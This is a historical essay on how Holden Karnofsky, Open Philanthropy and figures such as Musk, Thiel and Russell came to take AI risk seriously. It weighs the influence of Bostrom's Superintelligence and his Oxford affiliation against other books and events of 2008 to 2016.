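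Even so, he attributes the "most dramatic update" on this question to the book's publication and the general reaction to it. He skimmed the book before its release and felt its message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, "though more clearly and carefully stated". He says he would have strongly predicted that AI and machine learning researchers would ignore it, pan it or both.

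Instead the book attracted a lot of positive attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky saw some explicit criticisms, including from researchers in the field, but didn't find them compelling, and none of the criticisms used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends who worked on AI gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. All of this surprised him greatly.

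Two of Karnofsky's colleagues then attended a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico in January 2015. That March, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update Global Catastrophic Risks* called the conference a "major update", mainly because of the open letter that followed it. Karnofsky later explained that he had not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He had, however, assumed that there were strong hidden counterarguments, and the letter and the reports from the conference convinced him that there were none.

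His other reasons for changing his mind included learning more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error in pursuit of rewards. He thought reinforcement learning might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. Both methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, which his proposed tool required. This gave him a technical reason to abandon his main objection that did not depend on Bostrom or Oxford. *Superintelligence* discusses tools at some length, but Karnofsky doesn't list that discussion among the things that changed his mind.

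MIRI had also become better run. Karnofsky had come to think more highly of the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible and had first told him about SIAI. Reading the history of science and philanthropy had made him more open to projects based on reasoning rather than measured results. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he counts his changing social circle as a real but relatively minor influence.

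Karnofsky's account has real weaknesses as testimony about prestige. He wrote it in 2016, two years after the book, and the prediction that researchers would reject the book survives only in his recollection. He asked himself whether he had dismissed the ideas to avoid associating with low-status people. He didn't think so, but admitted he had no good way to tell. The earlier documents still support his main point, since he had told Tallinn in 2011 that a consensus of well-informed people would influence him.

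In 2014 and 2015, though, he saw much less than a consensus. One prominent researcher agreed, the published objections were weak, and many people had signed a broadly worded letter. The evidence had improved, but he also required less of it than before. He explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), his summary of the longer account, that no academic field counted as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI, so there was no body of experts whose consensus he could wait for.

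### How much silence from experts proves

A made-up numerical example shows why this mattered so much. Suppose someone who has heard the argument for AI risk gives it a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and then notices that no experts endorse it. By Bayes' rule, the probability after observing the silence is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{silence} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})}$$

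The answer depends on what the person believes about the experts:

| Belief about the experts | Chance of silence if the argument is sound | Chance of silence if it is unsound | Probability that it is sound, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would speak up for a sound argument | 20% | 95% | 2.3% |
| No field studies the question | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

The calculation is 0.02 divided by 0.875 in the first row and 0.09 divided by 0.945 in the second. Someone who gave the two beliefs equal weight would get about 6 per cent.

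The argument and the silence are the same in both rows. A person who moves from the first belief to the second becomes four times as confident in the argument without hearing anything new about AI. Karnofsky says something close to this happened to him. He had treated silence as strong evidence against SIAI, and later concluded it was very weak evidence.

Deferring to credentials is reasonable when experts' silence would be surprising if the claim were true. It normally would be if they study the question, have heard the claim and risk nothing by agreeing with it. If a stranger says a bridge is about to fall and no structural engineer who has inspected it agrees, a layperson can safely cross. Karnofsky learned that AI differed in all three respects. Researchers had mostly not studied the risk, many had apparently not encountered Bostrom's points, and some feared for their reputations. Each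 of these facts makes experts more likely to stay silent even if the argument is sound.

In 2012, Karnofsky's logic was respectable, but one of his factual assumptions was wrong. He could perhaps have learned this sooner by asking AI researchers what they thought of the argument and why. He had talked to friends in technical fields before writing his critique, but they often found the tool idea intuitive, which encouraged him to think he had found the experts' missing counterargument.

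Setting the old silence aside only returns the probability to about where it began. Raising it further would take new evidence, such as a good reception for the book. Suppose the reception Karnofsky saw had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the argument was sound and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't. The probability would then rise from 9.5 to 24 per cent. But if reviewers and public figures would have been nearly as kind to an unsound book by an Oxford professor, making the second figure 50 per cent, the probability would rise only to about 11 per cent.

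If Bostrom's academic position or publisher produced much of the praise, Karnofsky could learn little about the argument from it. He doesn't discuss this possibility in his 2016 account. It would not affect the first part of his change of mind, because people can learn that a field has never examined a question no matter why the field starts to do so.

His colleagues also had to interpret the signatures on the open letter. In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had probably not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern. In 2012, by contrast, Karnofsky had counted experts' lack of engagement against SIAI. A limited version of the 2015 argument is sound, though as stated it looks like one that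 no evidence could defeat. Experts' inattention makes it more likely that nobody is dealing with a danger, and so that a donor's money might achieve more, but it doesn't make the danger more likely to be real.

Open Philanthropy needed help even to identify the experts. Its staff described the signatories as highly credentialed based partly on a conversation with Amodei, who by then was working on AI at the Chinese technology company Baidu and advising the funder on science. He also told them that military uses might be among AI's most serious and least studied risks. They included that concern in their report alongside Bostrom's, so the case for funding the field did not rest on *Superintelligence* alone.

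### Reception, novelty and the Oxford name

Karnofsky's case suggests that the book's reception mattered more than any new arguments in it. He thought he had heard the message before, and he changed his mind when he saw how other people responded. But he was an unusual reader because he had been discussing these ideas for seven years, so little in them would surprise him, and he may have missed what was new in the book by skimming it. Many of the points were new to the AI researchers his friends described, even if Yudkowsky had made them years earlier. That novelty could have helped produce the reception that persuaded Karnofsky.

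Bostrom's professorship seems to have had little direct effect on Karnofsky. He had known of Bostrom's work for years, because SIAI's supporters had pointed him to "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's essay on the importance of preventing human extinction. In his 2016 account, Karnofsky uses that essay as an example of what had put him off the whole community. He describes it as about five pages of simple logic leading to a very unusual conclusion, with no deep investigation. He had also told SIAI in 2011 that publications in philosophy counted for little with him. If he remembers correctly, he expected the book to fail among researchers despite Bostrom's professorship.

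Any influence Oxford had on Karnofsky therefore probably came through other people. Public figures may have opened the book because of its author's academic position, its publisher or a recommendation. Researchers may have responded to its clarity, or to recent progress in their own field. Karnofsky saw only the book's reception, so his reasoning would have led him to the same conclusion if another publisher had released the same text and it had been received the same way.

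Bostrom's clearer exposition may also have helped change Karnofsky's mind indirectly, even though he found nothing new in it. In 2012, he had complained that SIAI's arguments were too vague for anyone to make a sharp case against them. Critics' failure to refute a vague argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Bostrom's detailed account gave researchers definite claims to attack. When their attacks still seemed weak to Karnofsky, he had better grounds for thinking that no decisive objection existed.

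Without the book, he seems more likely to have changed his mind later than not at all. By June 2014 he already suspected that experts had no good reason for their inactivity, and he hoped to make the cause a priority if that proved right. His move to San Francisco, the progress in reinforcement learning and the improvements at MIRI would all have happened anyway. How long the delay would have been is unclear, because the Puerto Rico conference also changed his mind and might not have taken the same form without the book.

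### The grants that followed

The funder began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project and then Open Philanthropy, and now operates as Coefficient Giving, according to the editor's note at the top of Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014). Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, served as its chief executive and left in April 2024.

GiveWell's first commitments were cautious. In March 2015, it called AI risk highly important but ranked it below biosecurity. Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for AI research through the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had organised the Puerto Rico conference, and Karnofsky's staff didn't know what useful work would remain for other donors. Karnofsky worried that the events that had convinced him might also have won over so many others that the field no longer needed his help.

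The first large AI grant came in August 2015, when the Open Philanthropy Project gave $1,186,000 to the same institute. The money supported proposals from the first round of Musk's programme, which was due to hand out about $6 million, according to *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* in the grants database of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. By September the staff were considering a full-time hire for AI risk, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). They then hired Daniel Dewey, first on a trial basis, and in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* they made AI risk a major priority for the coming year.

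During 2015, Karnofsky also significantly changed his view of how soon AI might transform society, which he says made the cause more appealing to him. The later grants therefore can't all be credited to the book or its reception.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million towards the launch of a research centre led by Russell at Berkeley. This was its largest AI grant so far and brought its total for the field to around $7.5 million, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted that October. Russell's agreement had helped to change Karnofsky's mind, and his centre received nearly three quarters of that total. When Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2015, MIRI and FHI were each running on about $1 million a year.

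## What other converts and insiders said moved them

Karnofsky wrote down his objections before he changed his mind. Most of the other people whose support made AI risk respectable did not, so the evidence for their reasons comes from interviews, blog posts, court testimony and the memories of people who watched them. The evidence for when they became interested is more reliable than the evidence for why. Five of the seven people in this table had shown an interest before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book did not introduce most of them to the subject.

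| Person | First recorded interest | How the idea reached them | What they credited | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | By September 2007 | SIAI | The prospect of superhuman machine intelligence | Funded SIAI; invested in DeepMind in 2010 |
| Jaan Tallinn | By May 2011 | SIAI | SIAI | Gave to SIAI; co-founded a research centre at Cambridge in 2012 |
| Elon Musk | 2012 | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind | A quarrel with Larry Page of Google, as the reason for OpenAI | Invested in DeepMind; recommended the book in August 2014; co-founded OpenAI in 2015 |
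| Stuart Russell | Talks in 2013 | Writing on AI, and contact with FHI | The history of nuclear physics, among other things | Co-wrote an article with Hawking; supported Bostrom in public |
| Stephen Hawking | Article of spring 2014 | Probably his co-authors | Unknown | Signed the open letter of January 2015 |
| Bill Gates | January 2015 | Musk, the book or both | Musk | Recommended the book |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 in public, earlier in private | Conversations with Thiel, and the book | The book | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015 |

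### Two investors whom SIAI reached directly

Thiel was advising SIAI by 2007. Reason's interview with him, *Technology Is at the Center*, begins that September at the party in his San Francisco house that launched the second Singularity Summit. The Singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes people and transforms the world. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", according to the magazine The New Atlantis.

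It isn't clear that Thiel meant saving the world from AI. He later described SIAI, which he had supported, as pushing an "accelerationist utopian technology", and said that by 2015 its circle had come to seem almost Luddite to him. Karnofsky had doubted in 2012 that Thiel shared SIAI's specific views, and Thiel's recollection supports that doubt. SIAI plainly reached Thiel and got his money without a university's help, but it may never have persuaded him that AI was dangerous.

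In the 2011 conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn said that SIAI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he estimated a double-digit percent chance of dying in an AI disaster. When Karnofsky said he saw few technical credentials at SIAI, Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch for the team himself. Karnofsky also thought SIAI should prove its competence by producing something it could sell along the way, such as translation software. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have another use.

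Tallinn believed he could judge the arguments and the people for himself, so he had less need of a professor's opinion. But he still relied on other people's standing when he tried to persuade Karnofsky. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". He also quoted Bostrom, and hoped to raise Karnofsky's objections with Bostrom in person the following week. In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, so he evidently thought a university's backing was worth having, even though he hadn't needed it himself.

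A lack of respectable support may even have attracted Thiel. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, opens by describing a start-up that made leather without killing an animal, helped by $350,000 from Thiel's foundation. A speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, lists SIAI's research among his causes, next to an institute that promotes floating settlements at sea. A *Book review* on LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable backing the company in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre, which it is for 2012. But an investor who reasons this way would not need approval from an institution like Oxford, and might lose interest after it was given.

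Investors of this kind can back an unpopular idea because they lose only their stake if it fails and may be almost alone in profiting if it succeeds. They also answer to nobody for how they spend their own money. A scientist who backs the same idea risks the respect of the colleagues who will judge their next paper or grant application. Officials have to justify themselves to ministers, voters and journalists who have never heard of the idea, and "a professor at Oxford says so" is a much easier justification than a long series of online essays. This would explain why SIAI did best with technology investors, though Thiel and Tallinn are only its known successes. Without a list of the wealthy people who heard SIAI's case and gave nothing, nobody can say how often the direct approach worked.

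### Musk before the tweet

When Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, he wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By then he had been worrying about AI for about two years. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and then invited him to his rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ended it on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

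Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit, so Musk is not the only source for the story. Gizmodo retells a New York Times version in which Musk wanted to escape overpopulation and Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars. The wording differs, but the setting, the warning and Musk's silence are the same in both accounts. Gizmodo adds that Hassabis was looking for investment, so his warning was also part of a sales pitch.

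The meeting came about through people SIAI had brought together. According to The News International's *Elon Musk*, Thiel had organised the conference and invested in both men's companies. A blogger's *Book Review* of Mallaby's history says that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit to look for money and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with that introduction, and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference in 2011, but no step between Yudkowsky and Musk required an Oxford post, an Oxford publisher or a finished book.

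By the end of 2013, Musk had quarrelled with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and had tried to arrange financing to stop Google from buying DeepMind. He gives the quarrel, not Bostrom, as the origin of OpenAI. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against the company, he traced its whole history to Page's calling him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). He had an interest in telling it this way, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission and the anecdote makes that mission sound like the defence of humanity against Google. He also did badly as a witness. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer produced documents contradicting his testimony.

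But Musk didn't invent the story for the trial. Isaacson published it the year before Musk sued, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told".

Bostrom's book therefore gave Musk something to recommend, but did not convert him. If OUP had never published it, he would very probably have gone on warning people, but without a serious text to send them to.

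### Russell, Hawking, Gates and Altman

Russell also spoke out on AI risk before *Superintelligence* appeared, but he already had some contact with Bostrom's circle or SIAI's ideas. The 2009 edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky's chapter from the Oxford volume. In 2013 he took part in a panel on the subject at a leading AI conference, and that September, according to Sandberg, he gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy of AI that FHI hosted in Oxford.

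In 2015 Russell told Khatchadourian that he had been studying how physicists behaved before the invention of nuclear weapons. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell tells AI researchers this story to show that experts can be wrong about how far off a breakthrough is. He also told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown that the problems Bostrom described weren't real. Both points concern the argument itself rather than Bostrom's job.

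In spring 2014 Russell, Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark were among those who wrote a newspaper article on the dangers of AI. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and that its long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it. The article came out about three months before the book.

People who lived through these events sometimes misremember their order, since it is easy to mistake what came before a famous book for one of its effects. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, implied that Russell began speaking out after the book's publication, then corrected himself in a later essay. Khatchadourian wrote in 2015 that Hawking had "echoed" the book's warning, though he may have been thinking of Hawking's later statements.

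Of the people in the table, Gates is the most likely to have been reached first by Bostrom's book, but the evidence is thin. In an online Q&A in January 2015, he said that he agreed with Musk about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. Later that year, at a talk in China, he asked how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is" and recommended the book. These statements look like part of an endorsement cascade, in which Musk's opinion gave Gates a reason to take the subject seriously and Gates's opinion gave others a reason to do the same. But Gates could also have said these things if he and Musk, both well informed, had each found the argument convincing.

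Altman praised the book in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Hagey reports that Altman had also discussed DeepMind's progress with Thiel, and that those conversations contributed to OpenAI. Without a date for the conversations, we can't tell whether Altman first learned of the danger from the book or was already worried and found it a respectable source to cite.

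People may be sincere but wrong about what convinced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, explained their choice by its quality, and denied that its position had influenced them. A billionaire who read Bostrom because Bostrom was at Oxford, and then found him convincing, would probably also credit the arguments. The dates are useful partly because they don't depend on people knowing what convinced them.

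### Why most scientists and officials did not follow

The argument had reached leading AI researchers five years before the book. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and president of the field's main professional association, convened a meeting at Asilomar in California. He told Khatchadourian that he had known I. J. Good, and had watched people outside the field study Good's old paper like a "Bible". He thought researchers should examine the idea even if they considered it crazy. Most attendees were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. They worried that the meeting rested on "a perception of urgency", which Khatchadourian attributes largely to transhumanists. They concluded that nearer problems deserved more attention.

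The source of the idea counted against it. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics avoided it because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" people. An Oxford professor could help make the subject respectable, but he could do much less about the other common objection, that the danger was too remote. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute, conceded that the field would one day have to face these questions, and said that much of the disagreement was about time scale.

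The case of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, shows that agreeing with the argument could change little. In 2015 he told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070. He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is close to Bostrom's central worry. Asked why he continued his research, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Hinton already thought control would be difficult, so Bostrom needed to persuade him that the problem was urgent, and a university post is weak evidence of urgency.

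Progress in AI was stronger evidence. Khatchadourian places the deep learning revolution between the sceptical meeting at Asilomar and the friendlier one in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Someone had advised Tegmark, who hosted the Puerto Rico meeting, to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fights. Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom's session started, people were ready to listen to each other. Bostrom's book also came out between the two meetings, so the change in mood doesn't show whether the book or the progress in AI mattered more.

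Krueger remembers a much less receptive field. He had entered it to take part in the deep learning boom, and he recalls machine learning researchers dismissing *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". They ignored Russell because they associated him with "good old-fashioned AI", the methods used before machine learning took over. Russell's textbook made him an authority to funders and journalists, but it gave him little standing with people who thought his kind of AI was out of date. Krueger is committed to the cause and was writing years later, but Khatchadourian heard similar dismissals at the time.

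Krueger's account complicates Karnofsky's conversion, because Krueger says many researchers treated the book just as Karnofsky had expected. The two may have heard from different people, since Karnofsky was mostly watching prominent figures while Krueger was talking to ordinary researchers. If so, Karnofsky revised his view partly because the book did well with a small and unusually visible group.

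By 2016 Krueger found his colleagues polite instead of hostile. He credits the change to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper published that year, and to the first workshop on the subject at a top machine learning conference. Sandberg writes that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's researchers responded partly by publishing at AI conferences. FHI's Oxford affiliation had not convinced these practitioners, who wanted work that met their own field's standards.

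Officials left fewer accounts of what moved them. Musk got a private meeting with President Obama in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulation. By Musk's account, the only one available, Obama "got it" but was not going to do anything. Bostrom's book had been out for ten months, so neither the book nor Musk's fame was enough to make Obama act. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations that October and also addressed a presidential commission in Washington, though these invitations show only that officials agreed to hear the argument. His position probably helped him get them, and SIAI's network of investors and conferences offered no obvious equivalent.

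### Musk's endorsement and the book's tone

Rob Bensinger, who was working at MIRI in 2014, later recalled that the Hawking article had a negligible impact and that "the Musk stuff" had a huge one. He said this in an online discussion about whether people should speak bluntly about AI risk or try to sound respectable. If he is right, scientific fame was not enough to give the article much impact, since Hawking was probably the best-known scientist alive and Russell's name was on it too.

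Musk had closer ties to the people who built and financed software companies, and within months he had also promised money for research. People at MIRI would easily have seen those effects. It would have been harder for them to see an article making newspaper readers or scientists slightly more sympathetic, so Bensinger may have underrated the article. Tegmark, who co-wrote it, also contributed in another way by later hosting the Puerto Rico conference.

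The person Bensinger was talking to replied that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, and asked whether he could have had the same impact without it. To this person, the book looked like normal scholarship, written by an Oxford philosopher, published by a university press and reviewed in major newspapers, so it might show that sober, respectable writing got people to talk openly about AI risk. Musk had already been concerned for two years when the book came out, which weakens the claim that he was reacting to it. But the book may still have added to his impact, because people may have taken him more seriously when he recommended a scholarly work than if he had only said he was afraid.

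Bensinger agreed the book was extremely important, but disputed that it was a good model of respectability. Its tone was academic and heavily hedged, but he considered its contents "almost maximally sci-fi weirdo", and much stranger than most later introductions to the subject. Khatchadourian, who had no stake in that discussion, also found some passages so speculative that they were hard to take seriously. So Bostrom succeeded without leaving out the strange parts.

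This may mean that readers tolerate strange ideas better than cautious advocates assume, in which case SIAI's writers lost little by being odd. Or readers may have tolerated these ideas because an Oxford professor had presented them calmly, in which case the author's standing mattered a great deal. Bensinger's view is closer to the first, which suits an institute that has always favoured plain speaking, but his evidence fits the second equally well. To tell which is right, we would need a book as strange and as sober by someone without Bostrom's position.

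### What FHI's staff thought of Oxford

FHI's staff were well placed to judge what Oxford gave them, and their verdict is mixed. Sandberg writes that the Martin School pressed its researchers to explain how their work could change the world and supported their efforts to reach policymakers. He also quotes a member who listed "legitimization" among the things FHI had given to later organisations. Sandberg recalls that many of the institute's topics had once drawn "sneers of derision".

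Sandberg is far more specific about the drawbacks of being part of the university. One administrator invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. It was nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from outside philosophy. In 2020 the faculty froze fundraising and hiring, and FHI left much of its largest grant unspent. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to avoid "credentialist constraints".

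He credits FHI's achievements mostly to its people and its culture, including a tolerance for eccentrics and little interest in credentials or mainstream acceptance. His sources had reasons to see it this way. Oxford had just closed their institute, and few researchers would want to credit their success to their university's name. They had also never sent out the same papers under a different affiliation. The staff bore most of the burdens of the affiliation and remember them in detail, while much of any benefit would have come from how it influenced readers, editors and officials they never met.

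In a footnote, Sandberg collects four British newspaper headlines about FHI's work that he found amusing. Two attribute warnings about AI to an "Oxford boffin" and an "Oxford prof" without naming the researcher.

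## Similar claims under other authors and publishers

British headline writers evidently thought "Oxford" would interest readers more than a researcher's name. Between 2008 and 2014, several other works made claims like Bostrom's but lacked his post, his publisher or both, so they offer a rough check on how much the post and publisher mattered. An author from SIAI published with OUP, an Oxford researcher published with MIRI, a documentary film-maker published with a large trade house, and a leading philosopher published in a journal. None of these works was nearly as successful as *Superintelligence*.

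Cases like these can show that a factor was not enough for success. For example, if a little-known author published by OUP got little attention, then OUP's name doesn't guarantee success. The name might still have been necessary, or have helped a better-placed author a great deal.

### The Oxford imprint without an Oxford author

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is a little under 40 pages long. Much of it is about how people go wrong when they think about AI. One mistake, which he calls the giant cheesecake fallacy, is to conclude that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligent machine could build them, without asking why it would want to. He also describes two ways of failing to make a machine friendly. Its makers might choose a goal that is bad even when achieved perfectly, or choose a good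 goal but build a machine that does something else. He illustrates the second with a story, possibly a legend, about an army neural network that was meant to find tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

A reader in 2008 could therefore get most of the basic case from an OUP book. Bostrom, who co-edited the volume, advertises it as the work of 26 leading experts, with a foreword by Martin Rees. So Yudkowsky had the backing of an Oxford editor and an eminent scientist as well as the imprint, which is a closer connection to Oxford than "an outsider published by OUP" suggests.

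The chapter reached Russell, whose textbook cited it the following year, but it is impossible to know whether he would have cited the same text from SIAI's website. None of the seven converts and supporters in the previous section credited the chapter.

Even so, Yudkowsky's chapter is a poor comparison for *Superintelligence*. Newspapers rarely review single chapters of books. The book also had chapters on nuclear war, terrorism, global warming and totalitarianism, so even an attentive reader would have come away thinking of AI as one of many dangers. The chapter also came out before the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s.

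A second chapter removes some of these differences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's paper on the ethics of AI appeared in a Cambridge University Press handbook in 2014, so it had an Oxford professor as co-author, a publisher as respected as OUP, and the right date for the comparison. But it was 19 pages long, written for academics, and partly about whether machines could themselves deserve moral consideration. If neither chapter attracted much public attention, the simplest explanation is that book chapters generally don't.

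### An Oxford post without the Oxford imprint

In February 2014, five months before *Superintelligence* came out, MIRI released a short e-book called *Smarter Than Us*. MIRI had commissioned it from Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and research fellow at FHI. The release announcement, *New eBook* (2014), calls him "Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong", which made his Oxford affiliation easy for readers to see.

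Like Bostrom, Armstrong argued that people owe their position to intelligence rather than strength, and would lose it to more intelligent machines. He concentrated on the difficulty of telling such a machine what to do. Computers do what people say, which may not be what they mean, so someone would have to spell out all human values, including the parts that people never need to explain to each other. In *"Smarter Than Us" is out!* (2014), his LessWrong post about the book's release, he warned that getting one piece wrong, such as the definition of consciousness, might lose nearly all the value people had hoped for, rather than just 1 per cent of it.

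Regular readers of the forum found little new in Armstrong's book and didn't expect to. One called it the briefest cogent summary he had seen. Another had long wanted introductions to the subject at about 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words, and counted Armstrong's book as the 20,000-word one and, tentatively, Bostrom's forthcoming book as the 200,000-word one.

They also discussed whether the format would hurt its credibility. When someone asked for a paper edition for that reason, a MIRI staff member replied that *Superintelligence* would be out later that year, in hardback and "emblazoned with the word 'Oxford.'" Another participant said that someone new to the subject would first want to know whether a well-known expert from a credible institution had written the book, and planned to wait for Bostrom's before recommending anything to "the normals". These people were guessing how others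 would react, but they did so before *Superintelligence* had any reviews, whereas most testimony about the Oxford name comes from people who already knew how the book had been received.

The participants disagreed about whether readers are right to trust a publisher. One thought self-publishing on paper would be deceptive, because readers assume somebody has vetted a printed book. Another replied that publishers care about accuracy only as far as it affects sales, and will readily publish pseudoscience. A third said his own publisher had paid someone to check every footnote. All of them could be right, since publishers differ. Publication by a press like OUP is some evidence that a book isn't nonsense, but weak evidence that its claims about AI that doesn't exist yet are correct.

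Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) seems to have drawn very little attention. Ben Goertzel reviewed it in *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, and he and Armstrong argued about it, but Goertzel had already been debating these ideas for years. The Living Library, a website that lists new publications, reprinted part of the blurb. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) puts income from all its e-books that year at about $7,000. At the book's suggested price of $2.99, that would be about 2,300 copies, though buyers could pay nothing and some of the money came from other titles. MIRI attributed the great increase in public discussion during 2014 mostly to other people, naming Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, and called *Superintelligence* the best available summary of the problem MIRI exists to solve.

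Armstrong and Bostrom worked in the same institute, held similar views and published in the same year, but the comparison between their books is limited because MIRI made almost no effort to sell Armstrong's e-book. Its staff member explained that arranging a paperback would take several hours that colleagues could use better, and described the question as about the twentieth most important decision of his week. A print edition did follow later. The book's obscurity therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that an Oxford author needs promotion. It is much weaker evidence of how a properly marketed book by Armstrong would have done. The two men also differed in rank, since Armstrong was a research fellow and Bostrom was a professor who ran the institute.

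Bostrom's own earlier papers are a better test of the post, because the author and the job stay the same. He had written about superintelligence since 1998. His 2003 paper was six pages long and appeared in a conference volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. The two careful papers of 2012 appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a specialist journal. His model of AI races was a technical report that was not published in a journal until 2016.

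Bostrom's Oxford post got him noticed. Aeon published a long profile of him more than a year before the book, and in 2013 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted "the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom" in a New Yorker article about someone else's work. Journalists already considered him worth quoting on the end of the world. But the post was not enough to bring his arguments about AI to a mass audience, even after nine years as a director. That changed in 2014, when he had a long book, OUP was selling it, and machine learning was in the news.

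### A trade book from the year before

*Our Final Invention*, the book Marcus was reviewing, had a general audience and good timing, but its author was not a scholar. James Barrat had made documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS. Thomas Dunne Books, part of the Macmillan group, published the book in 2013. Barrat wrote that machines could match and then surpass human intelligence in as little as a decade, and that they would have survival drives much like people's own. He built the book around interviews with AI researchers and found that most of them knew about the danger but spent no time on it.

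Critics outside the community took Barrat's book seriously. Bailey, in *Is Skynet inevitable?*, called it a "terrific new book". Marcus thought Barrat made a strong case for being "at least a little worried", and the Oxford Martin School, FHI's home, posted the text of Marcus's article on its website. Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, a December column for the Washington Post, urged readers who would read only one book about frightening technology to choose Barrat's. He also asked President Obama to announce a commission on AI in his next State of the Union address, which Obama did not do. Still, seven months before *Superintelligence* went on sale, a journalist's book had prompted a columnist at a national newspaper to call for government action.

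Miller was worried about sounding like a crank, so he told readers that the people raising the alarm "aren't cranks" and offered as proof Tallinn and Rees, calling Rees "a dean of Britain's science establishment". Barrat's own credentials apparently weren't enough. The reviewer in the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine* was more generous, and thought the book's foremost merit was how credibly Barrat distanced himself from earlier "fantasists". Both men evidently thought that a film-maker writing about killer machines had to overcome some suspicion, and an Oxford professor might have faced less.

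Barrat even had Musk's support. When Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, he added that, "while on the subject of AI risk", Barrat's book was "also worth reading", as quoted in The CEO Library's *Our Final Invention*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* still mentioned both recommendations that October. Musk's approval alone can't explain why only *Superintelligence* became the standard reference, since he endorsed both books within days of each other. But he recommended Barrat's second and without the comparison to nuclear weapons, and it had already been out for most of a year.

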